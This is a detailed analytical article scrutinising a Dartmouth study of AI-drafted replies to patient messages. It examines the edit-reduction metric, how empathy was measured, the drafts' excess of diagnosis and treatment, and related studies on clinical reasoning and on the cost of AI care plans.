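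Not all of that one-third drop applies to edit-F1, because most of it came from synonyms, which the Dartmouth judge already allows for. Insertions and deletions alone fell by about 16%. But a translator working from an Arabic sentence has much less freedom than a nurse answering a patient's message, so the gap between editing and writing separately could well be wider for replies to patients.

The eye surgeons' work supports the same conclusion. The answers they wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, while the drafts they were given to edit averaged about four times that. If Sharma and colleagues had used the short answers as reference replies, they would have predicted that the surgeons would delete at least three-quarters of a typical draft. But the surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged.

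Part of the reason is that the drafts were decent. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers that began as drafts more accurate and complete than those written from scratch. But the surgeons also left in text that they would not have written themselves. One kept a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair, though he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". When a clinician leaves a passage unchanged, the draft may have saved work or the clinician may have missed a mistake, and counting edits doesn't distinguish the two. The questions were also general and came without a patient's chart, so the surgeons probably kept standard text more readily than clinicians would in primary care.

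The Dutch hospital's records contain a similar contrast. When clinicians began with the draft and kept at least a tenth of it, the word overlap between the draft and the final reply was typically 86%, by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues' measure. When they began with a blank page, the overlap with the unused draft was 16%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a draft, since clinicians presumably chose a blank page more often when the draft was poor.

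Doctors rewrite a good deal of one another's prose. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays and changed 45% of the text that physicians had written, compared with 32% of the AI's. That 45% is well below the roughly three-quarters of a colleague's reply that a clinician would delete under the Dartmouth method. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on characters and the other on sentences, and a summary of known events leaves less room for choice than a reply to a patient.

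Edit-F1 probably overstates how much clinicians would change in a draft they had decided to use. It is more useful for comparing models on the same messages than for predicting clinicians' workload.

### The 25-26% reduction

Seegmiller and colleagues write that their best models would bring a "25-26% reduction in clinician edits". The 26% is the edit-F1 score of Gemini with the themes. The 25% is the score of a Qwen3 model trained with TADPOLE, the best single model of that kind. Gemini's score comes from the 100 synthetic messages, and Qwen3's almost certainly does too, because the local models did much worse on real ones. On the two sets of real messages, no method of adapting the local models averaged above 0.15.

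As an example with Gemini's precision and recall, suppose the clinician's reply has 7 sentences, the draft has 15, and 3 match. Editing the draft then takes 4 additions and 12 deletions, or 16 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply takes 22, so editing saves 27%, which is close to the published figure. But writing the reply from a blank page takes only 7, so editing is more than twice the work.

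The result changes if deleting a sentence takes less work than adding one. If it takes a tenth of the work, editing the draft is equivalent to writing 5.2 sentences, compared with 7 when starting from a blank page, and the saving is 26% again. This is a coincidence, but it means that the published percentage could be about right. However, that percentage ignores the work of reading the draft. If reading each of the draft's 15 sentences also takes a tenth of the work of writing one, the total rises to 6.7 and the saving shrinks to 4%.

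Tim Burdick, the family physician on the team, guesses in Dartmouth's press release that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if a physician had to edit less than 30% of its content. He warns that editing 75% may take more time and energy than writing from scratch. Gemini, the best frontier model, had a precision of 0.20. By that measure, its average draft would lose 80% of its sentences, which is more than both of Burdick's figures.

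The team didn't adapt any model to an individual physician, although the press release attributes the 26% to adapting AI to "how individual physicians communicate". A general description of the eight themes raised Gemini's score from 0.23 to 0.26, and Claude reached 0.25 with only the short instruction, so most of the supposed reduction was there before any adaptation.

Two publications further changed the meaning of the 26% figure. Patient Care Online attributed it to TADPOLE, but it was the score of Gemini, which never had TADPOLE's training. *Writing patient messages with AI*, in Today's Hospitalist, described it as a 26% cut in the time physicians spent editing, although the researchers never measured editing time.

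## Empathy in the drafts and how patients receive it

Seegmiller and colleagues counted the share of replies with at least one empathetic sentence. It was 94% for the unadapted local models' drafts and 85% for clinicians' replies. Both figures are high, and they differ much less than the figures for diagnosis and treatment. NEPM went further, saying the study found that AI messages can be "more compassionate and empathetic than doctors".

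### What counts as an empathetic sentence

The researchers defined empathy broadly, counting statements such as "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous" and "Thank you for reaching out", as well as requests for patience.

One example that the researchers labeled by hand shows how little it took for a sentence to count as sympathetic. The patient's message is about bleeding after menopause. In her reply, the clinician thanks the patient for getting in touch and says she is sorry about "these troubling symptoms". The AI draft contains thanks for "bringing this to my attention", followed directly by a comment on how serious the bleeding could be. The labelers counted the two as a match because both supposedly express sympathy, although the matching passage of the draft contains only thanks.

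Clinicians rely on set phrases too. In the published examples, one clinician opens replies about weakness, seasonal allergies and itchy eyes with almost the same sentence about troubling symptoms. Such a sentence counts the same as one written with a particular patient in mind. The count records that empathy is present but doesn't measure warmth or sincerity, and no patient rated any of the replies.

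Sincerity may be too much to ask of an AI-drafted reply. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A system that feels nothing might meet that standard. But a thank-you that would fit any message doesn't show understanding, whether a model or a nurse writes it.

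### How often clinicians express empathy

The clinicians' 85% is an average of three rather different figures. The table gives them alongside the study's theme-level score for empathy, which measures how well the drafts' use of empathy matched the clinicians'. The last column, a calculation that isn't in the paper, gives the score a model would get if it put an empathetic sentence in every draft without reading the message.

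| Test set | Clinicians' replies with empathy | Score of unadapted local models | Score for empathy in every draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent-reply set | 81% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Nurse-written set | 76% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic-message set | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If clinicians express empathy in a share *p* of their replies, an imaginary model that expresses it in every draft has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). The real models scored almost the same. Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS all scored 0.99 on the synthetic messages, so they too must have put empathy in nearly every draft. Seegmiller and colleagues treat such scores as evidence that models write good empathetic content. But a model that opened every reply with a stock polite phrase could score just as well, so the scores don't show whether a model can tell when a patient needs sympathy.

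The 99% for the synthetic-message set comes from a single physician. Two nurses also answered 40 of the messages, and all three clinicians expressed empathy in only 53% of those cases. Since the physician almost always expressed empathy, at least one nurse must have left it out nearly half the time. The clinicians' overall share would be 81% if every reply, rather than every test set, counted equally.

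Preum told NEPM that doctors are often pressed for time and may focus on solving the problem rather than showing patients they have been heard. She said that AI doesn't get tired. All the clinicians her team interviewed wanted to write with empathy.

The study's figures don't support the sensible explanation that lack of time is the main obstacle to expressing empathy. The paid nurses, who had more time and a survey box for empathetic statements, expressed empathy slightly less often than the busy clinicians in the sent-reply set. The difference of five percentage points could easily be chance, and the two groups answered different messages. Still, if lack of time were the main obstacle, the nurses should have expressed empathy noticeably more often. They may have thought that some messages, such as a simple refill request, didn't call for sympathy, and they had to fill in the box only "if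 applicable".

### What happens when people rate the replies

Much of the belief that AI has a better bedside manner goes back to a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues. They had ChatGPT answer patients' questions from a public Reddit forum where volunteer doctors reply to strangers. Clinicians who didn't know which answers were which judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The Dartmouth clinicians' figure was 85%, which shows how much the result depends on the setting and on how empathy is defined. A doctor who answers a stranger's post for free has little reason to begin with thanks, and the raters in the 2023 study judged whole answers rather than looking for a single kind sentence.

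*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 similar comparisons from 2023 and 2024. In 13, at least one chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings than the human professionals. The reviewers could pool 13 of the studies, all of ChatGPT, and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. With an advantage that large, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

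Results varied widely around the average. Only two of the 15 studies used replies that professionals wrote to their own patients with access to their records, as they do in a portal, and those two had opposite results. ChatGPT had an advantage of 0.48 standard deviations for messages to internal medicine clinics, while doctors had an advantage of 0.99 for messages to dermatologists. The study by Ayers and colleagues found one of the largest effects in the review, 1.91 in ChatGPT's favor. The forum result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic.

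How researchers measure empathy also matters. Fourteen of the 15 studies used improvised measures, mostly a single question with a scale from 1 to 5. The other study used a ten-item questionnaire that other researchers had validated, scored from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists on it, a very small difference of 0.15 standard deviations. One study is too few to show that better questionnaires would generally shrink the advantage, but it is a reason to distrust the larger numbers.

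Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a pooled advantage of 1.02 standard deviations. This adds little independent support because they pooled only four studies and their review covers some of the same research, including the forum study and the one with neurologists. They found no randomized trials of how these tools affect communication.

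#### Who does the rating

The raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were clinicians, students, lay people or patients, all judging replies to questions someone else had written. A person waiting to hear whether a lump is serious may care much more or much less about tone than a rater does.

Clinicians' ratings can't simply replace patients' ratings either. One study in the review had rheumatologists and patients with lupus rate answers about the disease from 0 to 10. In Chinese, the rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's answers 0.48 points higher than those of other rheumatologists, while the patients rated them only 0.18 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In English, the patients rated ChatGPT's answers 1.32 points higher, while the rheumatologists rated the two sets almost equally.

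#### Longer replies

Raters tend to find longer replies more empathetic. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicted how compassionate people found a response. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, also included in Howcroft and colleagues' review, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathetic than those of surgeons and other staff, but the difference was not statistically significant when ChatGPT's answers were brief.

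Some of the text that makes a draft seem caring may also make it slow to edit, which would make it harder to save clinicians time.

### Measuring emotion in the text

Two studies from 2026 examined the wording of replies, and their results are hard to reconcile. For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had paid doctors to answer on the telehealth website iCliniq. In May 2025 they put these questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two of the authors then labeled each sentence or phrase as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, such as compassion, hope or fear.

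Nearly every reply from both doctors and chatbots was mostly neutral, but the chatbots' replies contained a wider range of emotions. Thirteen of the doctors' replies expressed no emotion, compared with one of Gemini's and none of ChatGPT's. The additional emotion was not always comforting. Compared with the doctors' replies, Gemini's more often had fear as the second most common category, and ChatGPT's less often had hope. Under the study's definitions, a warning that something could be dangerous counts as fear, so a cautious reply can be scored as emotional.

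Length probably explains part of the wider range. Gemini's replies averaged 889 words, ChatGPT's 477 and the doctors' 194. The chatbots' replies were also harder to read, so patients may have more trouble finding the kind sentences in them.

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) used questions from the same website but had a program pick the dominant emotion in each reply. The program labelled 33% of the doctors' replies "caring", compared with 82% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92% of those by GPT-5. In Burns and colleagues' hand count, all the doctors' replies from this website were mainly neutral. A single warm sentence can determine the program's label for a whole reply but has less effect on a count of sentences. Both methods suggest that chatbots add emotional language, but the 92% figure doesn't measure how many patients would feel cared for.

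Barone and colleagues also had people rate answers to medical questions from 1 to 5. The "physician" answers in this part were reference texts from the websites of American government health agencies, not replies written to a particular patient. Patients rated their emotional tone 2.3 on average. GPT-5's answers also averaged 2.3 without special instructions, and 3.8 when the researchers told it to be empathetic. Claude's rose from 3.1 to 3.8. This suggests that the warmth of a model's answers depends heavily on its instructions.

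The ratings deserve some caution. The article describes the expert assessment as simulated in one place and human in another, and the spread of the experts' scores matches what two raters would produce. The patients' low opinion of government web pages is also very weak evidence of how they would rate a message from their own doctor.

### When readers know that AI wrote the reply

In nearly all of these studies, the raters didn't know which replies came from AI. A clinic that tells its patients about AI drafting can't count on the same reaction.

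Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested separately how an answer's text and its stated author affect ratings of empathy. They reused 65 of the 195 forum questions from the 2023 study, with the original answers by doctors and ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 American adults, recruited online, read one question and one answer and imagined being the patient. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, and varied at random whether this was true. The table shows the average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

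| Who really wrote the answer | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it | Readers believed a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| A doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Believing that a chatbot had written an answer lowered readers' ratings by 0.25 to 0.35 points, while the text itself made a difference of about one point. When readers knew the true source, they still rated ChatGPT's answers higher than the doctors', 3.30 to 2.58. They also trusted ChatGPT's answers more, 3.58 to 3.12.

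So disclosure reduced ChatGPT's advantage but did not come close to eliminating it. Earlier research was less favorable. Ruben and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people felt less heard after learning that a response came from a chatbot rather than a person. Howcroft and colleagues describe online emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users knew about the AI. The results may differ because someone in distress who wants company minds a machine more than someone with a question about blood pressure does.

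Ruben and colleagues' result is hard to apply to a patient portal because the doctors were again volunteers on a forum, and the readers had no relationship with them. The researchers also left out answers that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. The Dartmouth clinicians differed most from the models in replies of this kind. A reader might find a good question more caring than a paragraph of reassurance, but this experiment couldn't detect that.

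The sample may also be skewed. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed any of several checks, including one on who had supposedly written the answer. The groups that believed a doctor had written it ended up about twice as large as the others. If people who were told about a chatbot failed the checks more often, those who remained may have been unusually attentive or unusually comfortable with AI.

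Most importantly, readers saw only two labels, chatbot or doctor. A portal reply that begins as an AI draft is the work of both, and a clinic might tell patients that AI helped write it and their doctor checked it. Patients could find a message with that label more empathetic than one labeled "chatbot" because a doctor takes responsibility for it. They could also find it less empathetic if they feel that their own doctor couldn't be bothered to write. Ruben and colleagues think clinics have an ethical duty to disclose AI's help even if doing so makes the message seem less empathetic to patients.

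### Would doctors sound more empathetic?

A draft can make a doctor sound more empathetic only if it contains something the doctor would have left out, the doctor keeps it, and the patient appreciates it. The Dartmouth figures relate only to the first condition. Of the replies clinicians sent, 81% already contained an empathetic sentence, so drafts could add a first one to at most about one reply in five. Drafts might also improve the empathetic sentences clinicians already write, but the study didn't measure their quality.

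The rating studies give better support to NEPM's headline because their readers often preferred the AI text, but the evidence from real clinics is limited and mixed. It is reasonable to expect drafts to make some doctors' messages sound kinder, but none of these studies has shown that a doctor's own patients feel better cared for as a result.

In Dartmouth's press release, Preum suggests a more modest use of AI, which is to "nudge" doctors to show more understanding and let them write the words. The paper recommends such prompts mainly for themes on which clinicians disagree, and empathy is one of the themes on which they agree most. Still, the idea has advantages, because the doctor has no long draft to read and the patient receives a sentence that the doctor chose to write.

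The study includes a rough test of this idea. The survey's empathy box prompted nurses with a list of things to acknowledge or encourage, but they still left empathy out of 24% of their replies. Nurses would probably start to ignore a prompt that appeared on every message. One that appeared only when a patient sounded frightened or discouraged might work better, but it would need a model that can tell when sympathy is needed, and the Dartmouth scores don't establish that a model can do this.

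Howcroft and colleagues suggest reversing the division of labor, so that the clinician writes the reply and AI improves its tone. Barone and colleagues tried something similar by having five models rewrite the government health texts. Patients' ratings for emotional tone rose from 2.3 to between 4.2 and 4.9, but the experts' average rating for accuracy fell from 5 to 4 for three of the models, even though the models had only been asked to change the style. A clinician would therefore have to reread her message before sending it to make sure its meaning hadn't changed.

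Doctors could also learn from the chatbots without using them. When Ruben and colleagues' assistants compared the forum answers, the largest difference was that the doctors seemed more hurried. ChatGPT's answers also acknowledged feelings more and better showed that the writer had taken in the details. The researchers suggest teaching medical students phrases such as "It's understandable that you're feeling anxious". They also warn that readers may have liked these phrases partly because they don't expect doctors to use them. If every portal message contained one, patients might stop noticing, and a patient whose doctor is brusque in person might not believe it.

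## More diagnosis and treatment, fewer questions

Nearly all the drafts and most of the clinicians' replies contained a kind sentence, but the rest of their content differed much more. The unadapted local models included medical assessment, such as an explanation of a symptom, in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and medical planning, such as a test or a treatment, in 82%, compared with 19%. The models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and about medications in 5%, compared with 30%. Seegmiller and colleagues averaged all these figures over the three test sets, and the models' figures over the three local models as well.

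NEPM's headline about overdiagnosis and overtreatment presumably comes from these numbers. NEPM also reported that some participating physicians told the researchers they didn't want to use AI because the models overdiagnosed so much, but the paper has no such finding.

### The woman with nausea

The clearest example of the difference, from Dartmouth's press release, is a 32-year-old patient with constant nausea. The AI draft discussed her reflux drug and her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

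The draft uses the patient's medication list, which the model already had in the chart summary. A pregnancy that the patient hasn't noticed or mentioned isn't in her chart, so the only way to find out is to ask. Nausea is a common early sign of pregnancy. If she might be pregnant, she needs a test, and someone should check that her medications are safe for her to keep taking. If she isn't, the drug and her diet are still possible explanations, and she has only had to send one more message.

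If a busy clinician had sent the draft unchanged and the woman was pregnant, she might have spent weeks adjusting her meals. That would be a missed diagnosis, which is close to the opposite of overdiagnosis. The example is good evidence that a model can settle on an explanation too early, but it doesn't show a model diagnosing a disease that would never have harmed the patient.

It is also a single case that the university chose for publicity, and the local models could behave differently. In one draft in the paper, Aloe, working from only the short instruction, asked a nauseated patient sensible questions about stomach pain, bloating, new medications or supplements, and recent changes in diet, though such drafts were rare.

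### The gaps in each test set

The clinicians' averages combine three very different sets of replies. Seegmiller and colleagues report the clinicians' share for each set but only an average for the drafts, which still limits how high or low the drafts' share could have been in any one set. For example, the drafts' average for medical planning was 82%, so at least 46% of the drafts in each set must have included it. With any less, the average would be below 82% even if every draft in the other two sets included it. The last column of the table gives these limits, which could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

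| Theme | Clinicians, sent-reply set | Clinicians, nurse-written set | Clinicians, synthetic-message set | Unadapted local models, average | Limit for the models in any one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment | 38% | 31% | 33% | 89% | At least 67% |
| Medical planning | 27% | 24% | 5% | 82% | At least 46% |
| Symptom questions | 5% | 23% | 79% | 2% | At most 6% |
| Medication questions | 2% | 9% | 79% | 5% | At most 15% |

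The models offered more assessment and planning than clinicians in every set. Clinicians included planning in at most 27% of replies in any set, while the models must have included it in at least about 46% of drafts. This part of the finding holds whether the clinicians were busy or had time to think.

The shortage of questions is less consistent. In the replies that patients actually received, clinicians asked about symptoms only 5% of the time, and the models may have asked just as often. The difference is clear in the nurse-written set and much larger in the synthetic-message set. Without the synthetic messages, the clinicians' average falls from 36% to 14% for symptom questions and from 30% to between 5% and 6% for medication questions, where it is about the same as the models' overall average. The large gap in medication questions therefore comes from 100 partly artificial messages,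 all answered by one physician.

The models asked as few questions as busy clinicians did in writing. That doesn't mean the models asked enough, since busy clinicians may skip questions they would like to ask. But the clinicians also seldom offered explanations or treatment in their replies. Their most common theme after empathy was care coordination (who will contact whom and when), which appeared in 58% of sent replies. The models, however, gave an explanation and a plan without asking more questions.

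### How much length could explain

The drafts were also longer, which gave them more chances to contain any given theme. The unadapted local models wrote about 2.6 times as many sentences as the clinician for synthetic messages, 3.7 times as many for the nurse-written set and 4.8 times as many for the sent-reply set.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this could matter. In the nurse-written set, 69% of replies contain no medical assessment. If a draft were just 3.7 replies from this set joined together, the chance that it contained no assessment would be 0.69 to the power of 3.7, or about 25%, so about 75% of drafts would contain some. The table gives the average result over the three sets.

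| Theme | Clinicians' replies | Clinicians' replies made as long as the drafts | Unadapted local models' drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment | 34% | 76% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 51% | 82% |
| Symptom questions | 36% | 61% | 2% |
| Medication questions | 30% | 46% | 5% |

The calculation overstates the effect of length, because sentences on the same theme tend to cluster. A clinician who explains one test result will probably explain the next one too. Even so, length could account for much of the gap in assessment and a fair part of the gap in planning. It can't explain the lack of questions, since the models' drafts were much longer and still contained hardly any.

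Shares such as the 89% don't show how much of each message was about diagnosis, because a draft or a clinician's reply counts as containing assessment whether it has one explanatory sentence or ten.

### What the scores suggest about Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS

The published shares cover only the local models. For the three frontier models, Seegmiller and colleagues give only theme-level scores, but readers can still infer something about how often those models used each theme.

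As with empathy, a model that includes a theme in every draft scores 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of clinicians' replies with that theme. That score is 0.50 for medical assessment, which appears in 33% of the clinicians' replies to synthetic messages, and 0.10 for medical planning, which appears in 5%.

| Theme | Score for the theme in every draft | GPT-OSS | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
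| Medical assessment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Medical planning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Symptom questions | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Medication questions | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

With the short instruction, the three frontier models very probably explained causes or results in nearly every draft, much like the local models. All three scored 0.50 for assessment, exactly what a model would get by always giving one. A model could also score 0.50 by giving an assessment in 66% of its drafts, including one in three-quarters of the cases where the physician did, but it would be quite a coincidence for three models to reach the same score in such different ways.

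The inference is much weaker for planning. Only five of the physician's 100 replies contained any, so the score hardly depends on how often a model proposed treatment. A model that did so at random in half of its drafts would score about 0.09 on average. Gemini's 0.12 is slightly higher than a model could score by always including planning, which implies that Gemini included it in at most about 80 of its 100 drafts. The frontier models may have proposed treatment as often as the local ones did, but we can't tell from these scores.

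The scores for questions are more informative because the physician asked so many. To score 0.49, Claude must have asked about symptoms in at least 26% of its drafts. If its questions were unrelated to when the physician asked, the figure would be about 36%. The same reasoning gives 21% to 29% for GPT-OSS and 7% to 9% for Gemini. So two of the three frontier models, Claude and GPT-OSS, asked far more often than the local models, though still much less often than the physician, at 79%. NEPM's statement that the models didn't ask key follow-up questions is too sweeping for these two.

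### Why this is not yet overdiagnosis

Seegmiller and colleagues had no data on patient outcomes, so they couldn't count cases of overdiagnosis or overtreatment. They warn only that the models' behavior can lead to such cases. There are also reasons to doubt that an excess of the two themes is a good proxy for either problem.

Some of the additional assessment is sound medicine. In the draft about bleeding after menopause, Aloe wrote that it can be a sign of something more serious and that it is important to investigate further. Doctors generally investigate such bleeding because it is sometimes the first sign of womb cancer. The sentence adds to the count of diagnostic content, but leaving it out could be more dangerous than including it. Another draft, whose content raises the totals in the same way, is closer to what worries Preum. It responds to a patient's decision to switch by recommending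 a different medication, and the published excerpt contains no question.

The program that labels the sentences is also fairly weak on these two themes, with F1 scores of 0.67 for medical assessment and 0.71 for medical planning. Its errors affect long drafts more than short replies. If it wrongly labeled one in twenty non-assessment sentences as assessment, a four-sentence reply with no assessment would have a 19% chance of being mislabeled, and a 15-sentence draft would have a 54% chance. Nobody has published the real error rate, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the reported one. The gap is unlikely to disappear, at least for planning, because the program found planning in only 5% of the clinicians' replies to synthetic messages and so clearly doesn't apply that label freely.

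Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the near absence of planning in clinicians' replies to the synthetic messages as reluctance to treat patients through the portal. The clinicians' low figures don't measure how much care patients need, either. One patient in that set has had itchy eyes for weeks, suspects allergies and asks whether to keep taking the usual medicine or try something else. Neither published reply answers this. One clinician asks three questions and tells the patient to call for an appointment if the symptoms persist or get worse. The other asks six, tells the patient to book an appointment in any case, and lists symptoms that would require a visit to the emergency department.

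Those clinicians put off diagnosis and treatment until they knew more or could see the patient. They didn't necessarily intend less of either, since an appointment may well end with a test and a prescription. A model's draft that suggested allergy eye drops might save this patient a visit, or it might miss an infection. Counting themes in a single message can't show which approach leads to more care overall, let alone more unnecessary care.

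The clinicians' figures are probably a little lower because nurses have limited authority to diagnose and prescribe. But this can't explain much of the gap in assessment, since the physician gave assessments about as often as the nurses did.

#### When physicians judged the drafts

The missing evidence is a clinician's judgment of whether the proposed care was appropriate, and a study at Ohio State University provides some. For *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two primary care physicians reviewed 201 replies that Epic's tool, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had drafted to real patient messages. The physicians recorded strengths and weaknesses in five areas of communication, and a draft could have both in the same area.

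The physicians found appropriate next steps in 36% of the drafts and inappropriate or premature ones in 19%. In one premature case, a patient wanted a specific blood test and the AI drafted a reply agreeing to it, although the physicians thought the patient should first be asked more questions and evaluated. Such a reply could lead to unnecessary care. But appropriate next steps were about twice as common as inappropriate or premature ones, so a plan in a draft is not necessarily overtreatment.

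Lee and colleagues found that, of the 139 drafts that weren't about clerical matters, 30% had useful questions and 37% had questions that were out of place or redundant. At least 37% therefore contained questions, a far higher share than among drafts from the Dartmouth local models. The hospital had revised its instructions to the model over several rounds, which may explain the difference. The results also suggest that counting questions isn't enough, since more drafts had poor questions than useful ones.

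The physicians judged the drafts without seeing the patients' charts and agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-3.5 is also very old, so the proportions could be quite different for a current model, but the distinction between a plan and a premature plan would still apply.

### Why models answer before they ask

Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that models explain and recommend so much because developers train them to be helpful and safe. In a common form of this training, people compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. An explanation with advice looks helpful straight away, but a question helps only once the patient replies, so a model trained on single answers would have little chance to learn that a question can be the better response.

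The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as intuition and didn't test it. Their short instruction to the model may also have contributed, because they didn't mention that the patient can write back. A model that treats its reply as the only one may include every likely cause and remedy.

#### The Mass General Brigham study

Another possibility is that models are bad at the early part of diagnosis, when the doctor has to keep several explanations in mind. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested this at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They gave 21 models 29 published teaching cases, one stage at a time. Each case began with the patient's history, examination findings and test results, followed by questions about the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the problem.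 Later questions covered further tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Dartmouth team also used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, but got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors remain uncertain and gradually narrow the list of possible diagnoses. The nausea example fits this pattern.

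The 80% failure rate reflects strict scoring. The questions asked the models to select every answer that applied, and a response failed if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right only about 20% of the time, so it would fail about 80% of such questions even though most of its judgments were correct. On the study's measure of average accuracy, the models scored between 81% and 90% across all types of question, and differential diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis.

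The failure rate also can't show that the models settled too early, because a model failed whether it listed one condition too many or one too few. The researchers switched off the optional reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem before answering and would probably have helped. They had no clinicians answer the same questions, so the study doesn't show that doctors would have done better.

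#### When the information is already there

A direct comparison found nearly the opposite. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians on the records of 79 real emergency patients in Boston. Other physicians rated the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing who had written them. When patients had just arrived, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 66% of cases, compared with 54% and 48% for the physicians. Its lead was smaller by hospital admission, when o1 and the physicians had more information.

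*Science* published a later version in April 2026. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model scored 67% in the first stage, which used 76 cases, and the physicians scored 50% to 55%. These raters looked for the right diagnosis on the list and didn't require a perfect set of options, which is one reason the results look so much better than those from Mass General Brigham.

Both studies test how a model uses information that someone else has collected. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out that o1 was giving a second opinion and wasn't making decisions in real time. Even when an emergency patient has just arrived, a nurse has usually asked about the problem and written down the answers. A portal message contains only what the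 patient chose to mention, so a model could be excellent at interpreting records and still write a poor first reply.

Recent tests in which models have to interview a patient support this distinction. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), models had to request information before making a diagnosis, and some made one without asking for findings that were available. When the researchers gave every model the evidence that the best interviewer had collected, the gap between the strongest and weakest models shrank from 32.5 to 11.4 percentage points. The weaker models had lost much of their accuracy by failing to collect the right facts, which better reasoning about the facts they had wouldn't have fixed. The strongest models were also limited by the questions they asked.

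Developers have worked on the problem since the Dartmouth study's models came out. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists asking for relevant context among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from June 2026. But the weakness remained in the GPT-6 models that followed. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested them with different simulated patients, and all three GPT-6 models scored 9 to 12 points lower with a private, hurried patient than with another one. In one pair of conversations that began identically, GPT-6 Sol kept to the point, as the hurried patient wanted, but never obtained some of the missing medical history. The other patient supplied more information, and the model used it. Patients probably leave out similar information in portal messages.

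## Whether AI recommends too much care in other clinical tasks

People complained that AI models were over-cautious before the Dartmouth study. In 2024 researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, doctors' notes from emergency department visits and asked whether each patient needed a hospital bed, a scan or antibiotics. Both models recommended these for too many patients. Those models are now obsolete, and there is more evidence on their successors, but it is more mixed.

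### The price of 200 care plans

In October 2026, Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University and colleagues published a cost comparison in the journal NEJM AI. They used 200 anonymized notes from American outpatient and emergency visits.

1. Each of 24 AI systems read the patient's presenting information and wrote a care plan.
2. Separate language models listed the orders in the AI's plan and in the plan that the treating physician had documented.
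3. The researchers priced every test and referral at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older Americans.

The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the physicians' plans $97, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) attributes the $314 to the 20 general-purpose models, whose individual averages ran from $209 to $599. Even the cheapest model's plans cost more than twice as much as the physicians'. The other four systems were presumably the ones built for medicine, whose recommendations Stanford Health Policy describes as no more restrained.

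According to TechTarget's figures, tests cost $176 per visit in the AI plans and $71 in the physicians' plans. That $105 difference is only about half of the total gap of $217, although TechTarget attributes the gap mainly to tests. Most of the rest of the gap must have come from referrals to specialists.

The additional tests were concentrated in the 133 visits (66.5% of the sample) where the doctor had ordered none. Stanford Health Policy writes that in those visits "every AI system recommended testing", while TechTarget reports that the systems added tests in 45% to 79% of them. These accounts can both be right if every system recommended tests in some of those visits. TechTarget's range works out to about 60 to 105 visits, depending on the system.

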